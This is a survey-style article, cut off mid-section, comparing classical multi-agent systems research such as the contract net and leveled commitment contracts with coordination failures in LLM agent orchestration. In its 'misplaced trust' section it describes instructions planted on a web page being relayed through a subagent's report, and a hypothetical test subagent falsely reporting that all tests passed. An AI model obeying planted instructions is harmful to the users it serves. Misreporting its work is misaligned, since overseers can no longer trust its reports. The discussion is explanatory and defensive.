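# What earlier multi-agent systems research anticipated about failures of LLM agent orchestration

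## Agents, orchestration and the ways joint work fails

An agent is a program that perceives its surroundings and chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. In a multi-agent system, several agents interact and no single agent has all the information or all the control. Researchers began to treat such systems as a separate field around 1980. Over the next 25 years or so, they developed ways for agents to divide tasks, keep commitments to one another, avoid waiting forever and decide which other agents to trust. They also recorded many cases in which these methods failed.

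Their results matter again because software companies now build agents around large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from text and can write prose and code. In a common arrangement, one agent, the orchestrator, splits a job among other agents, its subagents, and combines what they return. These agents edit files and run commands on real machines, so poor coordination can do serious damage. Researchers disagree about how much of the older work applies to LLM agents.

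### What counts as an agent

The word "agent" has never had a settled meaning. Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge (1998) acknowledged this in *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development*, and defined an agent as a computer system, placed in some environment, that is "capable of flexible autonomous action in order to meet its design objectives". A flexible system, in their sense, responds to changes in a timely way, takes the initiative when that is useful, and deals with other agents and with people. MYCIN, an early program that diagnosed blood infections, does not meet the definition because a user typed in all its information and it only gave advice in return. A thermostat senses and acts without help, but it is not flexible, so it does not meet the definition either.

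They listed four traits of a multi-agent system: each agent has incomplete information or abilities, there is no global control, the data are in different places, and each agent computes at its own pace. Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, defines it much more loosely as several agents working together, where an agent is an LLM "autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool here is any function the model can call, such as a web search or a command on a computer.

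An orchestrated system easily meets the second definition but only partly meets the first. The orchestrator decides who does what, which comes close to global control. But it does not choose a subagent's individual steps, and it usually learns of them only through the subagent's report. Because control is mostly central while knowledge is scattered, an older result that assumes nobody is in charge needs checking before anyone applies it.

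### Sensors, radios and the first workshops

Multi-agent systems research grew out of a practical problem with sensors. According to Lesser and Corkill's history of their laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Robert Kahn of DARPA, the US defence research agency, suggested in 1976 combining cheap microprocessors with packet radio, a forerunner of WiFi, so that scattered machines could interpret sensor data together. Lesser had worked on Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program that handled noisy input by weighing uncertain guesses against one another. He wondered whether the same method would work between machines that could exchange very little information. This led to Distributed Hearsay-II, one of the first multi-agent systems in what was then called "distributed AI".

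A sensor network shows why one computer would not be enough. In *Distributed Artificial Intelligence*, Nilsson (1981) imagined radar, infrared and acoustic stations, spread over perhaps thousands of miles, jointly tracking aircraft, missiles or ships. Each station had "at best a partial view" of the problem. He also wanted the network to lose only a little performance if a few stations failed, which a single central machine could not offer.

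In June 1980, 22 people met for a workshop on the new topic. Davis (1980), in *Report on the Workshop on Distributed AI*, added two more reasons for distributing the work: the stations produced too much data for any central site to process, and communicating took far more resources than computing. The machines should therefore spend most of their time computing and little of it communicating. He also assumed that the agents shared one task and were "perfectly willing to accommodate one another", an assumption that later researchers had to give up. He treated protection against agents with other aims as a separate subject.

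Davis divided joint work into four phases: breaking up the problem, distributing the parts, solving them, and assembling the answer. He identified two problems that can arise when the parts are less independent than they look. Sometimes a part can't be understood alone. For example, a single corner in a line drawing of blocks can have several readings, and the neighbouring corners are needed to determine which is right. In other cases, every part has a solution but the solutions clash. An engineer designing a circuit can often patch the clash afterwards, but in a building renovation, where rooms, wiring and plumbing constrain one another, the separate plans may conflict too badly to patch. The people or machines doing the parts then have to exchange partial solutions and assumptions while they work.

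### An orchestrated run, step by step

Suppose a developer runs an online shop and asks a coding agent to let customers close their accounts. The run goes through the same four phases. The shop is invented, but the example uses the mechanics that Anthropic describes in its documentation for Claude Code, a coding tool built on its models.

The orchestrator reads the request, looks through the repository (the project's files and their history) and splits the work among three subagents. The database subagent will change how the shop stores accounts. The page subagent will build the "close my account" page and the server code behind it, including the login check. The test subagent will write and run automated tests.

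The orchestrator then writes each subagent a message describing its task. This message matters a lot because a subagent normally starts with a fresh context window (the text a model can take into account at one time), so it does not see the developer's conversation or the files the orchestrator has already read. If the developer said an hour ago that the shop must keep old invoices, the database subagent won't know this unless the orchestrator repeats it or the project's standing instructions include it.

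Each subagent now works in a loop, reading a file, editing it, running a command and checking the result. By default the subagents run at the same time, in the background. The developer can give each its own worktree, a separate working copy of the repository, so that they don't overwrite each other's changes. Subagents can also launch their own subagents, by default up to three layers down. When a subagent finishes, the orchestrator receives its final report but not the rest of its working text. The orchestrator then merges the three sets of changes, runs the tests once more and tells the developer that the job is done.

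In 1980, Nilsson's stations had partial views because of geography and weak radio links. The orchestrator could open every file itself, but its system has partial views by design, to save room in the context window. Anthropic recommends subagents for side tasks that would otherwise flood the main conversation with search results, logs and file contents. Any one gap in knowledge is easier to fix than it was for Nilsson's stations, since someone can always put more into the message, but doing so everywhere would fill the context window again.

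The run can also fail in the same way as the building renovation. The database subagent keeps the customer's record because of the invoices and marks it "closed". The page subagent assumes that closing an account removes the record, so its login code checks only whether a record exists. Both pieces work when tested alone, but together they let a customer log in to a closed account. Separate worktrees do not prevent this, and lecture slides from UT Austin list the belief that they do as a common misunderstanding. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) adds that such conflicts are often discovered only at integration, when at least one agent's work needs a full revision.

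Davis advised exchanging assumptions early. In this design the exchange normally passes through the orchestrator, which has to notice that a detail from one subagent matters to another. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) identifies this as a weakness of the design and notes that critical details often disappear in the summaries after several handoffs of a task or finding between agents. The company recommends orchestrators for jobs whose parts depend little on one another, which is how closing an account looked when the orchestrator split it.

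### Deadlock, livelock, misallocation and misplaced trust

In a deadlock, each of several agents waits for another, so none can proceed. In the shop, the page subagent waits for the database subagent to name the new field, while the database subagent waits for the page subagent to say which fields the page needs. This requires a channel between the two, and Claude Code lets a subagent with the messaging tool write to other named agents.

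In a livelock, the agents keep acting but make no progress. For example, the test subagent rejects the page, the page subagent's fix breaks a second test, and the fix for that restores the first fault, so the cycle repeats. Anthropic describes this kind of oscillation between an agent that produces work and an agent that checks it, and advises limiting the number of rounds, with a fallback such as calling in a human. Without a limit, the run looks healthy from outside because the agents are busy, but the bill keeps growing.

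Misallocation means that a task goes to an unsuitable agent, to several agents by mistake, or to none. For example, the database and page subagents might both write code to cancel a departing customer's open orders, while no agent removes the customer from the mailing list. There is fairly direct evidence that this happens in practice. According to the slides from UT Austin, Anthropic found that vague requests to subagents produced duplicated searches and gaps. The lecturers recommend that each request specify the question, the permitted sources, the expected result and when to stop.

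Misplaced trust is reliance on another agent's report or instruction beyond what the evidence supports. For example, an orchestrator might merge a change because the test subagent reports that every test passed, when it ran only half of them. In a worse case, a stranger plants instructions on a web page, and a subagent that reads the page copies them into its report. Anthropic's Claude Code has a partial defence. It scans subagents' reports for text that imitates the tool's own messages, and delivers each result under a header stating that nothing in it carries the user's authority. The scan does not judge whether the content is malicious, and the header does not help the orchestrator determine whether "all tests passed" is true.

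### How the two generations of agents differ

The four failures can arise whenever agents depend on one another, so they unsurprisingly appear in both periods. The remedies may not carry over from one period to the other, because they often depend on how the agents work internally.

Programmers wrote the older agents' beliefs, goals and plans explicitly. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, contrast this with LLM agents, whose behaviour comes from a trained model that they call a big black box. In an older program, a rule such as "before you drop a goal, tell the others" runs whenever its condition holds, and a programmer can check this in the code. The same sentence in an LLM agent's instructions makes the behaviour more likely, but only repeated trials can show by how much. Adding a fact to an older system's knowledge base changes its answers from then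 on, whereas a fact in an LLM's prompt, as Bădică and colleagues point out, lasts for that query or session and doesn't change the model. Telling the database subagent about the invoices therefore does not inform the page subagent, even if both run on the same model.

Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems*, count among the classical systems many that learned their behaviour by trial and error, so classical and LLM systems cannot be cleanly divided into those that follow rules and those that learn. Those earlier systems learned one kind of task in one kind of setting, whereas an LLM brings general knowledge to a job that nobody trained it for.

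Many older agents exchanged messages in fixed formats. In the contract net, a 1980 protocol for assigning tasks by bidding, announcements, bids and awards were separate types of message, so a program that followed the protocol could not confuse a bid with an award. LLM agents write to one another in ordinary language, which can express almost anything and is therefore easier to misread. For example, "close the account" may mean delete it or disable it. Fixed types solved only part of the communication problem. They settled what sort of message had arrived, but the sender and receiver could still mean different things by the words inside it, a problem that Jennings and colleagues still called open in 1998.

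Claude Code's subagents are by default shorter-lived than the agents in some earlier systems. A sensor station stays in place, and by 1998 agents built with a platform called ARCHON were helping to manage electricity transport in northern Spain. In Claude Code, each call for a subagent creates a new instance by default, although the orchestrator can resume an earlier one with its history intact. Anthropic also describes teams whose members stay alive across many assignments. Short-lived agents are a problem for any method that judges an agent by its record, because the record must belong to the same agent over time. A name isn't enough to identify that agent, since a newer subagent can take over the name of an earlier one. Claude Code checks for this within a conversation and refuses to deliver a message if it has happened.

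### Three verdicts

An older finding, set against the evidence on LLM agents, can earn one of three verdicts.

- The problem and its remedy both carry over. A likely case is two agents writing to the same file, for which Anthropic points to known engineering fixes such as locking and versioning. These work on the file, whatever kind of program is doing the writing.
- The problem carries over but the remedy does not. The suspects are remedies that need an agent to follow a rule every time, or to keep one identity for years.
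- The older work did not foresee the problem. Planted text that turns a subagent's report into a carrier of orders is a candidate, though early work on deceitful agents has to be searched before anyone can be sure.

A shared vocabulary does not settle any of this. Bădică and colleagues report a warning from established multi-agent systems researchers that much writing on LLM systems borrows the field's terms without the principles behind them. Earlier researchers also disagreed about what those terms meant. The inventors of the contract net called it negotiation, but Jennings and colleagues replied that it was a method of allocating tasks.

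A finding transfers when the conditions that produced the failure are present again and the new agents have whatever property the remedy relied on. In Davis's report on the 1980 workshop, the Massachusetts group described stations that waited a set time for a neighbour's result, then carried on with the data they had. An LLM subagent that is never told the name of the new database field may also carry on, by guessing it. This differs from what the stations did, because they all treated the results they exchanged as tentative and used a method built to absorb errors. The subagent's guess looks like any other line of code, so unless something marks it as a guess, the orchestrator has no reason to check it.

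## 1980 to 1996: assigning tasks by bidding

In the online shop, the orchestrator alone decided which subagent got the database work and which got the page. In the contract net, the agents that will do the work take part in that decision. A node (one computer in a network) describes its task to the others, some of them bid for it, and the first node chooses among the bids. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) calls the underlying difficulty the connection problem. Nodes with tasks have to find suitable idle nodes, and idle nodes suitable tasks, although no node has an overview of the network.

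An earlier network, the Distributed Computing System, also used bidding. Its requests for bids contained only the name of a program and the memory it needed, and each bid listed the bidder's spare memory. That is enough to spread a load evenly, but a node with plenty of free memory may have no sensor, or have one in the wrong place. Smith therefore let the two sides exchange whatever descriptions the task required.

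In his terms, the manager of a task assigns it, monitors it and uses the result, and the contractor carries it out. A contractor that splits its task and contracts out the parts becomes their manager, so one node is often both a manager and a contractor at once.

### Smith's sensor network, message by message

Smith tried out the protocol in a simulator called CNET. His example is a network of sensors and processors that together map the vehicle traffic in a large area. Some nodes have plenty of computing power but no sensors, and others have sensors but little computing power. When the network starts up, each processing node has to find sensor nodes to supply it with signal data. As the manager, the processing node needs sensors of several types, well spread over its area, while a sensor node does best with the nearest manager, because that minimizes communication problems.

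The exchange begins when node 25, one of the managers, broadcasts a task announcement with four main slots:

- The task abstraction is a short description of the task. Node 25 gives the type of task ("signal") and its own position.
- The eligibility specification lists what a node must have in order to bid, which in this case is a sensor and a position in area A.
- The bid specification lists what a bid must contain: the bidder's position, and the name and type of each of its sensors.
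- The expiration time is the deadline for bids.

The eligibility specification prevents bids that the manager would certainly reject, and the bid specification keeps the remaining bids short and easy to compare.

Each eligible sensor node then ranks the announcement against the others it has received, in this case by distance to the manager. Smith thought a single priority number would not work for ranking in general, because it would require all nodes to agree on which tasks matter and importance to be measurable on one scale.

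The sensor node waits until just before the nearest manager's deadline, in case a still nearer manager makes an announcement, and then bids. Node 42's bid gives its position and lists three sensors, S1 and S2 of one type and T1 of another. A bid can also state what the node lacks, such as the program for a particular calculation, which the manager then sends with the award. This would not have helped the database subagent in the shop, because a node has to be able to tell that something is missing before it can request it, and the subagent could not tell that there was a rule about old invoices.

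Node 25 selects a set of bidders that covers its area with a suitable variety of sensors. Its award to node 42 lists only sensors S1 and S2, so T1 is not part of the contract. For other kinds of task, a manager can make the award as soon as it receives a satisfactory bid.

The contractor can send the manager an interim report with a partial result, then pause until the manager tells it to continue. When the work is done, it sends the result in a final report. The manager can also stop the work with a termination message, and the contractor then ends any subcontracts it has made for that task.

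When the right node is already known, the manager can skip the bidding and send that node a directed award. The orchestrator in the shop did something similar. As a safeguard, Smith had the chosen node reply with an acceptance or a refusal, and the refusal has a slot for a reason, such as ineligibility. He kept refusals separate from the lower-level reply that reports a garbled message, because resending a message does not help when the node cannot do the job.

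### Silence, backlogs and dead contractors

Smith acknowledged that this exchange can fail. Suppose node 25 announces its task and gets no bids. Every node may be busy, or the idle nodes that are eligible may rank the task too low to bid for it. It is also possible that no node can take the task, because the eligibility specification is too strict or because no node has the necessary data. Repeating the announcement makes sense in the first two cases and is pointless in the third, but the manager cannot tell them apart.

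His remedy was a set of special replies. If several announcements draw no bids, the manager can require nodes to send one of these replies at once, even if they are not free to bid.

- BUSY means that the node is eligible but occupied. If all the replies are of this kind, the manager waits and announces the task again later.
- INELIGIBLE means that the node does not meet the conditions. If this is the uniform reply, the manager may loosen them.
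- LOW RANKING means that the node has more attractive tasks to work on. The manager can wait for those to finish, or do the task itself when it becomes idle.

This fix is simple and does not depend on anything specific to sensors. A node only needs to be able to determine which of the three replies applies to it.

Even this is wasteful on a very busy network, because most announcements take up the channel and go unanswered. Smith therefore allowed the process to run in reverse. An idle node advertises that it is free, and any manager with a suitable task sends it a directed award.

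Binding bids cause a different problem. A node can have several bids outstanding and must accept any task it is awarded, so it may win several at once. It then does them in order of arrival. Meanwhile, other nodes may be idle, and an urgent task may wait behind a trivial one.

Smith considered several ways to prevent this, but each had a drawback. If nodes could refuse awards, every contract would need at least one more message. If each node could have only one bid outstanding, a losing node would sit idle until the deadline passed before learning that it had lost. Telling losers earlier would help a little but require a great many more messages. He kept bids binding and limited the damage by letting only idle nodes bid, with one bid at each opportunity. He called these choices tentative.

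Smith briefly describes how to recover when a contractor fails. Every contract links a manager to a particular contractor, so the manager can detect the failure, announce the task again and award it to another node. No single node's failure can block all bidding. The exchange of announcement, bid and award does not determine how long the manager should wait to hear from a contractor before giving up on it. If the manager gives up too soon, two nodes will do the same work, which is one form of misallocation.

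### Good local choices, poor overall matches

Even when every message arrives and every node works, bidding can pair tasks and nodes badly. *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving* (Davis and Smith, 1981) gives an example. Managers A and B each have a task, and nodes X and Y have bid for both. On a scale from 0 to 1, manager A rates X's bid at 0.9 and Y's at 0.8. Manager B rates X's bid at 0.8 and Y's at 0.2. Based on its own bids, each manager would choose X. Assigning Y to A's task and X to B's would make more sense, because A rates Y almost as highly as X.

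Neither manager can detect this without knowing the other's ratings, and sharing ratings before every award could take more communication than the better match is worth. A better bid may also arrive just after a manager has made its choice. Davis and Smith accepted both limits. In their few experiments, imperfect matching did not seriously reduce overall performance.

A single orchestrator has the advantage of being able to compare all the ratings before it assigns any work, so it can give X to the task that needs it more. Davis and Smith did not want such a node because, in a large network, it would receive requests for decisions faster than it could handle them, and if it failed, the whole system would fail. A coding job with three subagents is unlikely to overload its orchestrator, but it would still fail if the orchestrator did.

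Smith thought the contract net best suited to problems that form a hierarchy and break up into "relatively independent subtasks with little need for global information or synchronization". The subtasks should also be large, because announcing a task and collecting bids is wasted effort if the task is simple arithmetic. The sensor network fits this description well. A monitor node at the top combines maps of separate areas. Area contractors below it build those maps, and nodes further down group signals or classify, locate and track single vehicles.

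Even so, the parts were not fully independent. Davis and Smith let the nodes that classify vehicles communicate directly with the nodes that supply signals, outside the manager-contractor relationship. The network was simulated, and they acknowledged choosing some of the example's assumptions to show what the protocol could do. The example shows that the mechanism works when the job suits it, but not that most jobs do.

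Some 45 years later, Anthropic set almost the same condition when it advised using orchestrators for jobs whose parts depend little on one another. Neither method of assigning work includes a check that the condition holds. The job has already been split by the time a manager announces a task, and Davis and Smith admitted that this step was poorly understood. People could recognise a good or bad split, but they had few principles for producing a good one in advance. If the shop's orchestrator had invited bids for the database and the page, even the best possible bidders could have disagreed about what a closed account was.

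### Bidding what a job would cost

Smith left the contents of the slots and the rules for ranking tasks and bids to whoever built each system. Vidal points out in *Contract Net Task Allocation* that the standard protocol does not specify how much an agent should bid. The obvious candidate is the agent's marginal cost, the extra cost of adding this task to those it already has.

Sandholm (1993), in *An Implementation of the Contract Net Protocol Based on Marginal Cost Calculations*, turned this into a working system for road haulage. His program, TRACONET, has one agent for each dispatch centre. Each centre has its own trucks and deliveries, but their operating areas overlap, so one centre can sometimes make another's delivery more cheaply. The centres may belong to competing companies, whereas in the early work all the agents shared one aim.

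Each agent first plans its own routes. After that it trades deliveries with the others, using two quantities:

- The cost of adding a set of deliveries is the cost of the agent's routes with them, minus the cost of its routes as they stand.
- The saving from removing a set is the cost of the routes as they stand, minus their cost without that set.

The manager announces a delivery and the most it will pay, which is its estimate of what it would save by handing the delivery over. An agent that can add the delivery for less than this bids its added cost. The manager accepts the lowest bid if it is below the saving. If the estimates are right, each contract lowers the combined cost of the two centres, so the network moves towards a cheaper overall plan even though no computer plans deliveries for the whole network.

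The estimates were not always right, because the agents used quick approximations. The time needed to find the best routes grows exponentially with the number of deliveries, so for each bid the agents changed the existing routes as little as possible instead of planning new ones.

Sandholm tested the system on one week of real vehicle and delivery data from five centres around Finland, three belonging to one company and two to another. The data covered 771 deliveries and 77 vehicles. Each agent ran on its own workstation and completed 100 to 200 cycles of bidding, awarding and announcing in half an hour. Trading cut total transport costs by about 17% compared with the centres' initial routes. Those routes came from a quick approximate method, so a centre might have achieved some of the saving alone by planning its own routes better.

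The trading also produced a failure that Smith's small examples had not shown. Some agents received announcements faster than they could process them. Because bids were binding, an agent had to check before each bid that it could still make all its deliveries if all its outstanding bids won. The more bids it had outstanding, the longer this check took. Meanwhile, more announcements came in, which gave the agent more chances to bid and slowed it down further.

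The solution was to ignore announcements older than a set limit. This did little harm, because a bid on an old announcement would probably have reached the manager after the negotiation was over. To reduce the number of announcements, TRACONET also had each agent send at most one per cycle, and only to centres whose area included the delivery's destination.

### Two deliveries at the end of one road

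Trading deliveries one at a time can stop while savings remain, because the cost of a delivery depends on which others the truck is making. Suppose a manager has two deliveries in the same distant village. Giving one away saves only 2, because its truck still has to make the trip for the other. Giving both away saves 10. Another centre has a truck that passes near the village and could make one delivery for an extra 6, or both for 8. Moving both deliveries would therefore save 2 overall, but moving just one would add 4.

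| | Either delivery alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|
| Manager saves | 2 | 10 |
| Contractor's added cost | 6 | 8 |
| Net gain from the transfer | −4 | 2 |

If the manager announces one delivery, it will pay at most 2. The contractor needs at least 6, so it does not bid, and the same happens with the other delivery. If the manager announces the two as a package, it will pay up to 10 and the contractor needs 8. In the test runs, Sandholm set the price halfway between the manager's maximum and the bid, which is 9 here, so each side gains 1.

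The remedy is to announce tasks in groups that a bidder must take whole. It is hard to know which groups to try, because 20 deliveries form 190 pairs and more than a million possible groups of all sizes. TRACONET relied on rules of thumb, such as pairing a delivery with its neighbour on the route if removing both would save sufficiently more than removing the first alone. Sandholm called a plan k-optimal if no further exchange of k tasks between two agents would improve it. A plan that is optimal for one group size may not be optimal for another. The plan in the village example is 1-optimal, yet an exchange of two tasks improves it.

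The same dependence makes binding bids risky. Suppose the two village deliveries are now offered separately, and the contractor must bid for the second before it knows whether it has won the first. The second delivery will cost it 2 if it wins the first and 6 if it doesn't. A bid of 6 is safe but will often lose. If the contractor bids 2, which Sandholm called an opportunistic bid, and wins only the second delivery, it has promised to do a job for 2 that costs it 6.

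TRACONET's agents took a middle course and priced each bid as if none of their other bids would win. They sometimes had to accept an award that had become unprofitable after they bid. In a comparison run that allowed only one announcement and one bid at a time, every agent's costs fell steadily, but it took more cycles to reach the same savings.

### Leaving a contract for a set penalty

The manager and contractor could also trade the two village deliveries one at a time. The contractor takes the first for a payment of 2, although it costs 6, and loses 4. The manager would then save 8 by handing off the second, which the contractor can add at a cost of 2. If they agree on a price of 7, both end up 1 better off, as they did with the package. But the contractor has to accept a loss first and hope that the second deal follows. If the manager finds a different taker for the second delivery, a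 binding contract leaves the contractor with its loss of 4.

*Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol* (Sandholm and Lesser, 1996) proposed contracts that either side may leave by paying the other a penalty fixed in advance. The size of the penalty sets the level of commitment, from none when it is zero to effectively binding when it is very large. If the contractor in the village example could leave for a penalty of 1, it would risk at most 1 instead of 4. *Leveled-Commitment Contracting* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2002) described such contracts as an instrument for backtracking, which in computing means undoing earlier choices when a line of search fails.

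Smith's managers could already cancel a contract without penalty by sending a termination message. This worked because his contractors had no interests of their own that wasted effort could harm, unlike a company that has planned a truck route around a delivery.

An older way to handle an uncertain future is to write the possible events into the contract. Sandholm and Lesser (2001) raised three objections to this in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*: the parties often do not know what might happen, the combinations of events soon become too many to manage, and if only one side can observe an event, it may lie about it. If the parties can instead withdraw by paying a penalty, each can act on what it knows, and nobody has to verify the events.

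In one of their examples of this decision, a manager needs a job done and a contractor could do it, to use Smith's terms. Before the work starts, each will receive an outside offer. The manager's is the price at which somebody else would do the job, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The contractor's is what somebody else would pay for its time, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 110. Without a contract, the manager expects to pay 50 on average and the contractor expects to earn 55. They therefore cannot agree on a binding contract, because the manager will not pay more than 50 and the contractor will not take less than 55.

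Suppose the manager and contractor now agree on a price of 52.5, with a penalty of 30 if the manager leaves and 20 if the contractor does. The contractor has to decide first whether to leave, and neither knows the other's outside offer.

The manager leaves if the outside price plus the penalty of 30 is less than 52.5, that is, if the outside price is below 22.5. The chance of this is 22.5%.

A contractor that simply compared its two options would leave whenever its outside offer, minus the penalty of 20, was more than 52.5, so for any offer above 72.5. Suppose the offer is 80. Leaving brings in 80 − 20 = 60, which is better than 52.5. But the contractor can also wait. If the manager then leaves, the contractor is free to take the 80, pays no penalty and collects 30, which makes 110. If the manager stays, it gets 52.5. The average result of waiting is

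0.225 × 110 + 0.775 × 52.5 = 65.4,

which beats 60. So the contractor stays in a contract that it would rather be out of, in the hope that the manager will leave first and pay. By the same calculation, it leaves only if its offer is above 87.0.

This waiting can leave both sides worse off than if the contractor had broken the contract. Suppose the manager's outside price turns out to be 60. The manager stays, since 60 plus the penalty is far more than 52.5, and the contract goes ahead. The contractor earns 52.5 instead of the 60 it would have made by leaving. The manager pays 52.5. If the contractor had left, the manager would have paid 60 elsewhere and received 20, for a net cost of 40.

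Even with this flaw, the contract leaves both sides better off than they would be without one. On average the manager pays 45.8 and the contractor earns 61.7, in a case where no binding contract was possible. Sandholm and Lesser also proved more generally that for any binding contract, there is one with penalties that gives both sides a higher expected payoff, provided that the manager's outside price has some chance of falling below what the contractor can expect to earn elsewhere and that the contractor's outside offers have an upper limit.

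But both agents benefit from the contract only if the penalties are about right. For example, if the price is 52.5 and the manager is certain to stay, the contractor's penalty must be between 2.5 and about 34. With a lower penalty the manager would do better without the contract, and with a higher one the contractor would. Sandholm and Zhou (1999), in *Revenue Equivalence of Leveled Commitment Contracts*, found that all the rules they compared for leaving a contract give the same expected total benefit when the price and penalties are optimized for each rule. This holds only if the agents are neutral towards risk.

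Penalties also remove the cause of TRACONET's congestion. An agent that can pay to leave a contract does not have to check before every bid that it could honour all its outstanding bids at once. It can bid on a rough estimate, calculate carefully only if it wins, and leave if the contract turns out to be bad.

However, the calculation only works if both sides know how likely the various outside offers are and act to maximise their expected payoff. Above all, the penalty has to cost the agent something. A subagent that exists for one task has no money to lose, so whoever runs it would pay the charge for dropping the task, and there is no obvious reason why the charge should affect what the subagent does. The part of the idea that transfers more easily to subagents is that an agent gives notice when it drops a task, so the other side knows to look elsewhere. Researchers who studied joint commitment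 from 1990 onwards made giving this notice a duty to the whole team.

### Bids that the manager takes on trust

Node 42 lists sensors S1, S2 and T1 in its bid, and node 25, the manager, plans its coverage of the area accordingly. No step in the announcement, bid and award process checks that the list is accurate. If S2 has stopped working and node 42 has no record of the fault, the manager will award the contract and rely on signals it won't receive. The replies BUSY, INELIGIBLE and LOW RANKING also depend on a node having accurate information about its own state. A node that wrongly answers INELIGIBLE, for example, may lead the manager to loosen a condition that was correct.

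Smith could reasonably assume this because the same designers built all the nodes, a list of sensors is easy to keep accurate, and a node had nothing to gain by exaggerating. Davis and Smith kept Davis's earlier assumption that the agents are willing to help one another.

Sandholm's competing companies do have something to gain by misreporting their costs. In the village example, the announcement tells the contractor that the manager will pay up to 10. The contractor's true cost is 8, and an honest bid leads to a price of 9. If it bids 9.8 instead, the price is 9.9 and its profit almost doubles, from 1 to 1.9. A rival bidder would make this risky, but there is only one centre near the village. The manager can also gain by announcing a lower maximum. TRACONET's agents did neither, because Sandholm had programmed them to bid their estimated costs. The 17% saving therefore comes from honest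 bidders, and the test doesn't show how much of it would remain if the companies wrote their own bidding rules.

With levelled commitment, neither side has to report its outside offers honestly, because each keeps them private and pays if it leaves the contract. This does not address a contractor that stays and does the work badly. In all these systems, the manager chooses the bid with the lowest price or the best description. It finds out whether the bidder was capable of the task only when the result comes in, and only if it can judge the result.

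Even an honest bidder needs accurate information about its own abilities or costs. Node 42 reads its sensors from a list, and a TRACONET agent calculates its cost from its routes, so a programmer can trace a wrong bid to a wrong entry or a poor approximation. If an orchestrator invited LLM subagents to bid, each would write a description of its own abilities in the same way as it writes everything else. These descriptions would be useful in a contract net only if they were accurate, which only tests on actual models can establish.

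## 1981 to 1995: agents with partial and outdated information

Smith's contract net relied on each node having an accurate record of its own sensors and workload. In 1981 Lesser and Corkill instead assumed that agents would often be wrong about the world and about what the other agents were doing. They wanted a network that could still reach a good answer.

### Good answers from partly wrong results

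Designers at the time usually gave each machine complete and correct data before it computed anything. A machine that lacked data requested it and waited. With scattered sensors, this required a lot of communication, and one missing reading could delay the work.

Lesser and Corkill called their alternative the functionally accurate, cooperative approach. Each agent draws what conclusions it can from its own data, sends them to other agents as tentative results with a rating of how likely they are, and revises them when they conflict with the other agents' results. The system is functionally accurate if its final answer is good enough, even if some intermediate results were false.

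Suppose a western station detects a vehicle, but echoes leave it with two possible tracks, one turning north and the other continuing east. It rates the northern track slightly higher. An eastern station also has two candidates, one entering its area from the west and one from the south. Neither station can tell alone which of its candidates is correct. When they exchange candidates, only one pair forms a continuous track, in which the vehicle leaves the western area heading east and enters the eastern area at the right moment. Each station drops its other candidate, and neither has to send its raw signals.

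Lesser and Corkill (2015), in *Challenges for Multi-Agent Coordination Theory Based on Empirical Observations*, recalled that this strategy found the correct interpretation a high percentage of the time, although the agents exchanged only a limited number of high-level hypotheses. Later work by Carver and colleagues suggested that this was because an agent's own data often rule out most of the possibilities, leaving little for the other agents to settle.

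In the example, the exchange corrects the western station because the eastern station has different evidence. If both had picked up the same echo, they might have agreed on the northern track, and their agreement would have looked like confirmation. The approach also needs agents that label their guesses as guesses, rate them sensibly and drop them when better evidence arrives.

### How one station's mistake spreads

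To study such networks, Lesser and Corkill's group built the Distributed Vehicle Monitoring Testbed, a simulator of stations that track vehicles by sound. Each station combined signals into groups, groups into vehicles, and vehicles into patterns of movement, and rated every hypothesis. The researchers could change how much the sensors overlapped, how noisy the data were, and which stations sent results to which. Because they had created the vehicles, they knew the right answer and could identify wasted work.

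One kind of waste was distraction. A station with a noisy sensor may quickly form a highly rated track for a vehicle that does not exist and send it to its neighbours. The neighbours then search their own data for the rest of the track and put aside weaker hypotheses that are correct. If a neighbour finds a few faint signals that fit, it may report them back, giving the false track more support.

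Lesser and a colleague had already described "distracting communication" in 1980. As Lesser and Corkill define it, the information may be false, out of date, or misleadingly rated, or it may arrive after the receiver has moved on to a different part of the problem. If this happens often enough, the network keeps pursuing unproductive paths, so it takes longer, sends more messages, and reaches a less accurate solution or none.

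The 1980 work suggested three remedies. An agent can wait to send a result until it has done enough work to judge it, although its neighbours then wait longer for the result. Designers can improve the agent's problem solving so that it makes fewer errors. Agents can also tell each other what they are working on, which makes it easier to predict whether a result will be useful to the receiver.

Letting agents disagree is a further safeguard. In *Trends in Cooperative Distributed Problem Solving*, Durfee, Lesser and Corkill advised that a node should not necessarily ignore important local data that conflict with the network's preferred interpretation, because "the network might be wrong". They also wanted nodes to check one another's results by deriving them again, which is useful when the nodes have different expertise. They recommended against having two nodes with overlapping sensors and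 the same expertise interpret the same data if the second result would probably repeat the first.

These two pieces of advice conflict with the aim of saving effort, and Durfee and colleagues accepted that no network could maximise speed, reliability and economy of communication together. No one could calculate the right balance either. In 2015 Lesser and Corkill wrote that researchers still lacked a theory of how the amount and kind of wrong information affect a network's performance. Such a theory is difficult to develop because errors spread from one agent to others.

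### Sharing plans as well as results

Durfee and Lesser developed the third of those remedies into partial global planning, which they tried in the vehicle testbed. Each agent first plans its own work and sends the others a summary of its goal, the main steps, their order and roughly when it expects results. An agent that receives a summary looks for goals that belong together, as when two stations are following what may be the same vehicle. It combines the two plans into a partial global plan, removes duplicated steps and schedules earlier any step whose result would help the other agent. It then adjusts its own work to match, and repeats the process when plans change. The plan is partial because no agent needs to know what the whole network is doing. Two agents may hold different versions of the plan for a time.

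An early, rough result can be very useful in this scheme. In an example from Durfee and colleagues, one program designs the rooms of a house while others design the wiring and plumbing. A quick sketch of the kitchen helps the other programs predict where to concentrate their work. In the online shop, the database subagent could have announced, before writing any code, that it planned to mark accounts as closed rather than delete them. The page subagent would then have known to check for the mark at login. This would work only if the database subagent included that detail in its summary.

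The agents also have to follow their plans closely enough for others to rely on them. If they report every small change, their neighbours replan constantly, but if they report too little, the neighbours work from an outdated plan. Durfee's group varied how far an agent could depart from its plan before telling the others. According to Lesser and Corkill, allowing larger departures was sometimes better because constant coordination added so much overhead. In one case it was better even when the researchers ignored that overhead, since frequent replanning kept making agents undo their work.

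In the early 1990s Decker and Lesser created TAEMS, a language for describing how tasks affect one another, whatever the tasks are about. Three of its relations can occur between the subagents in the shop:

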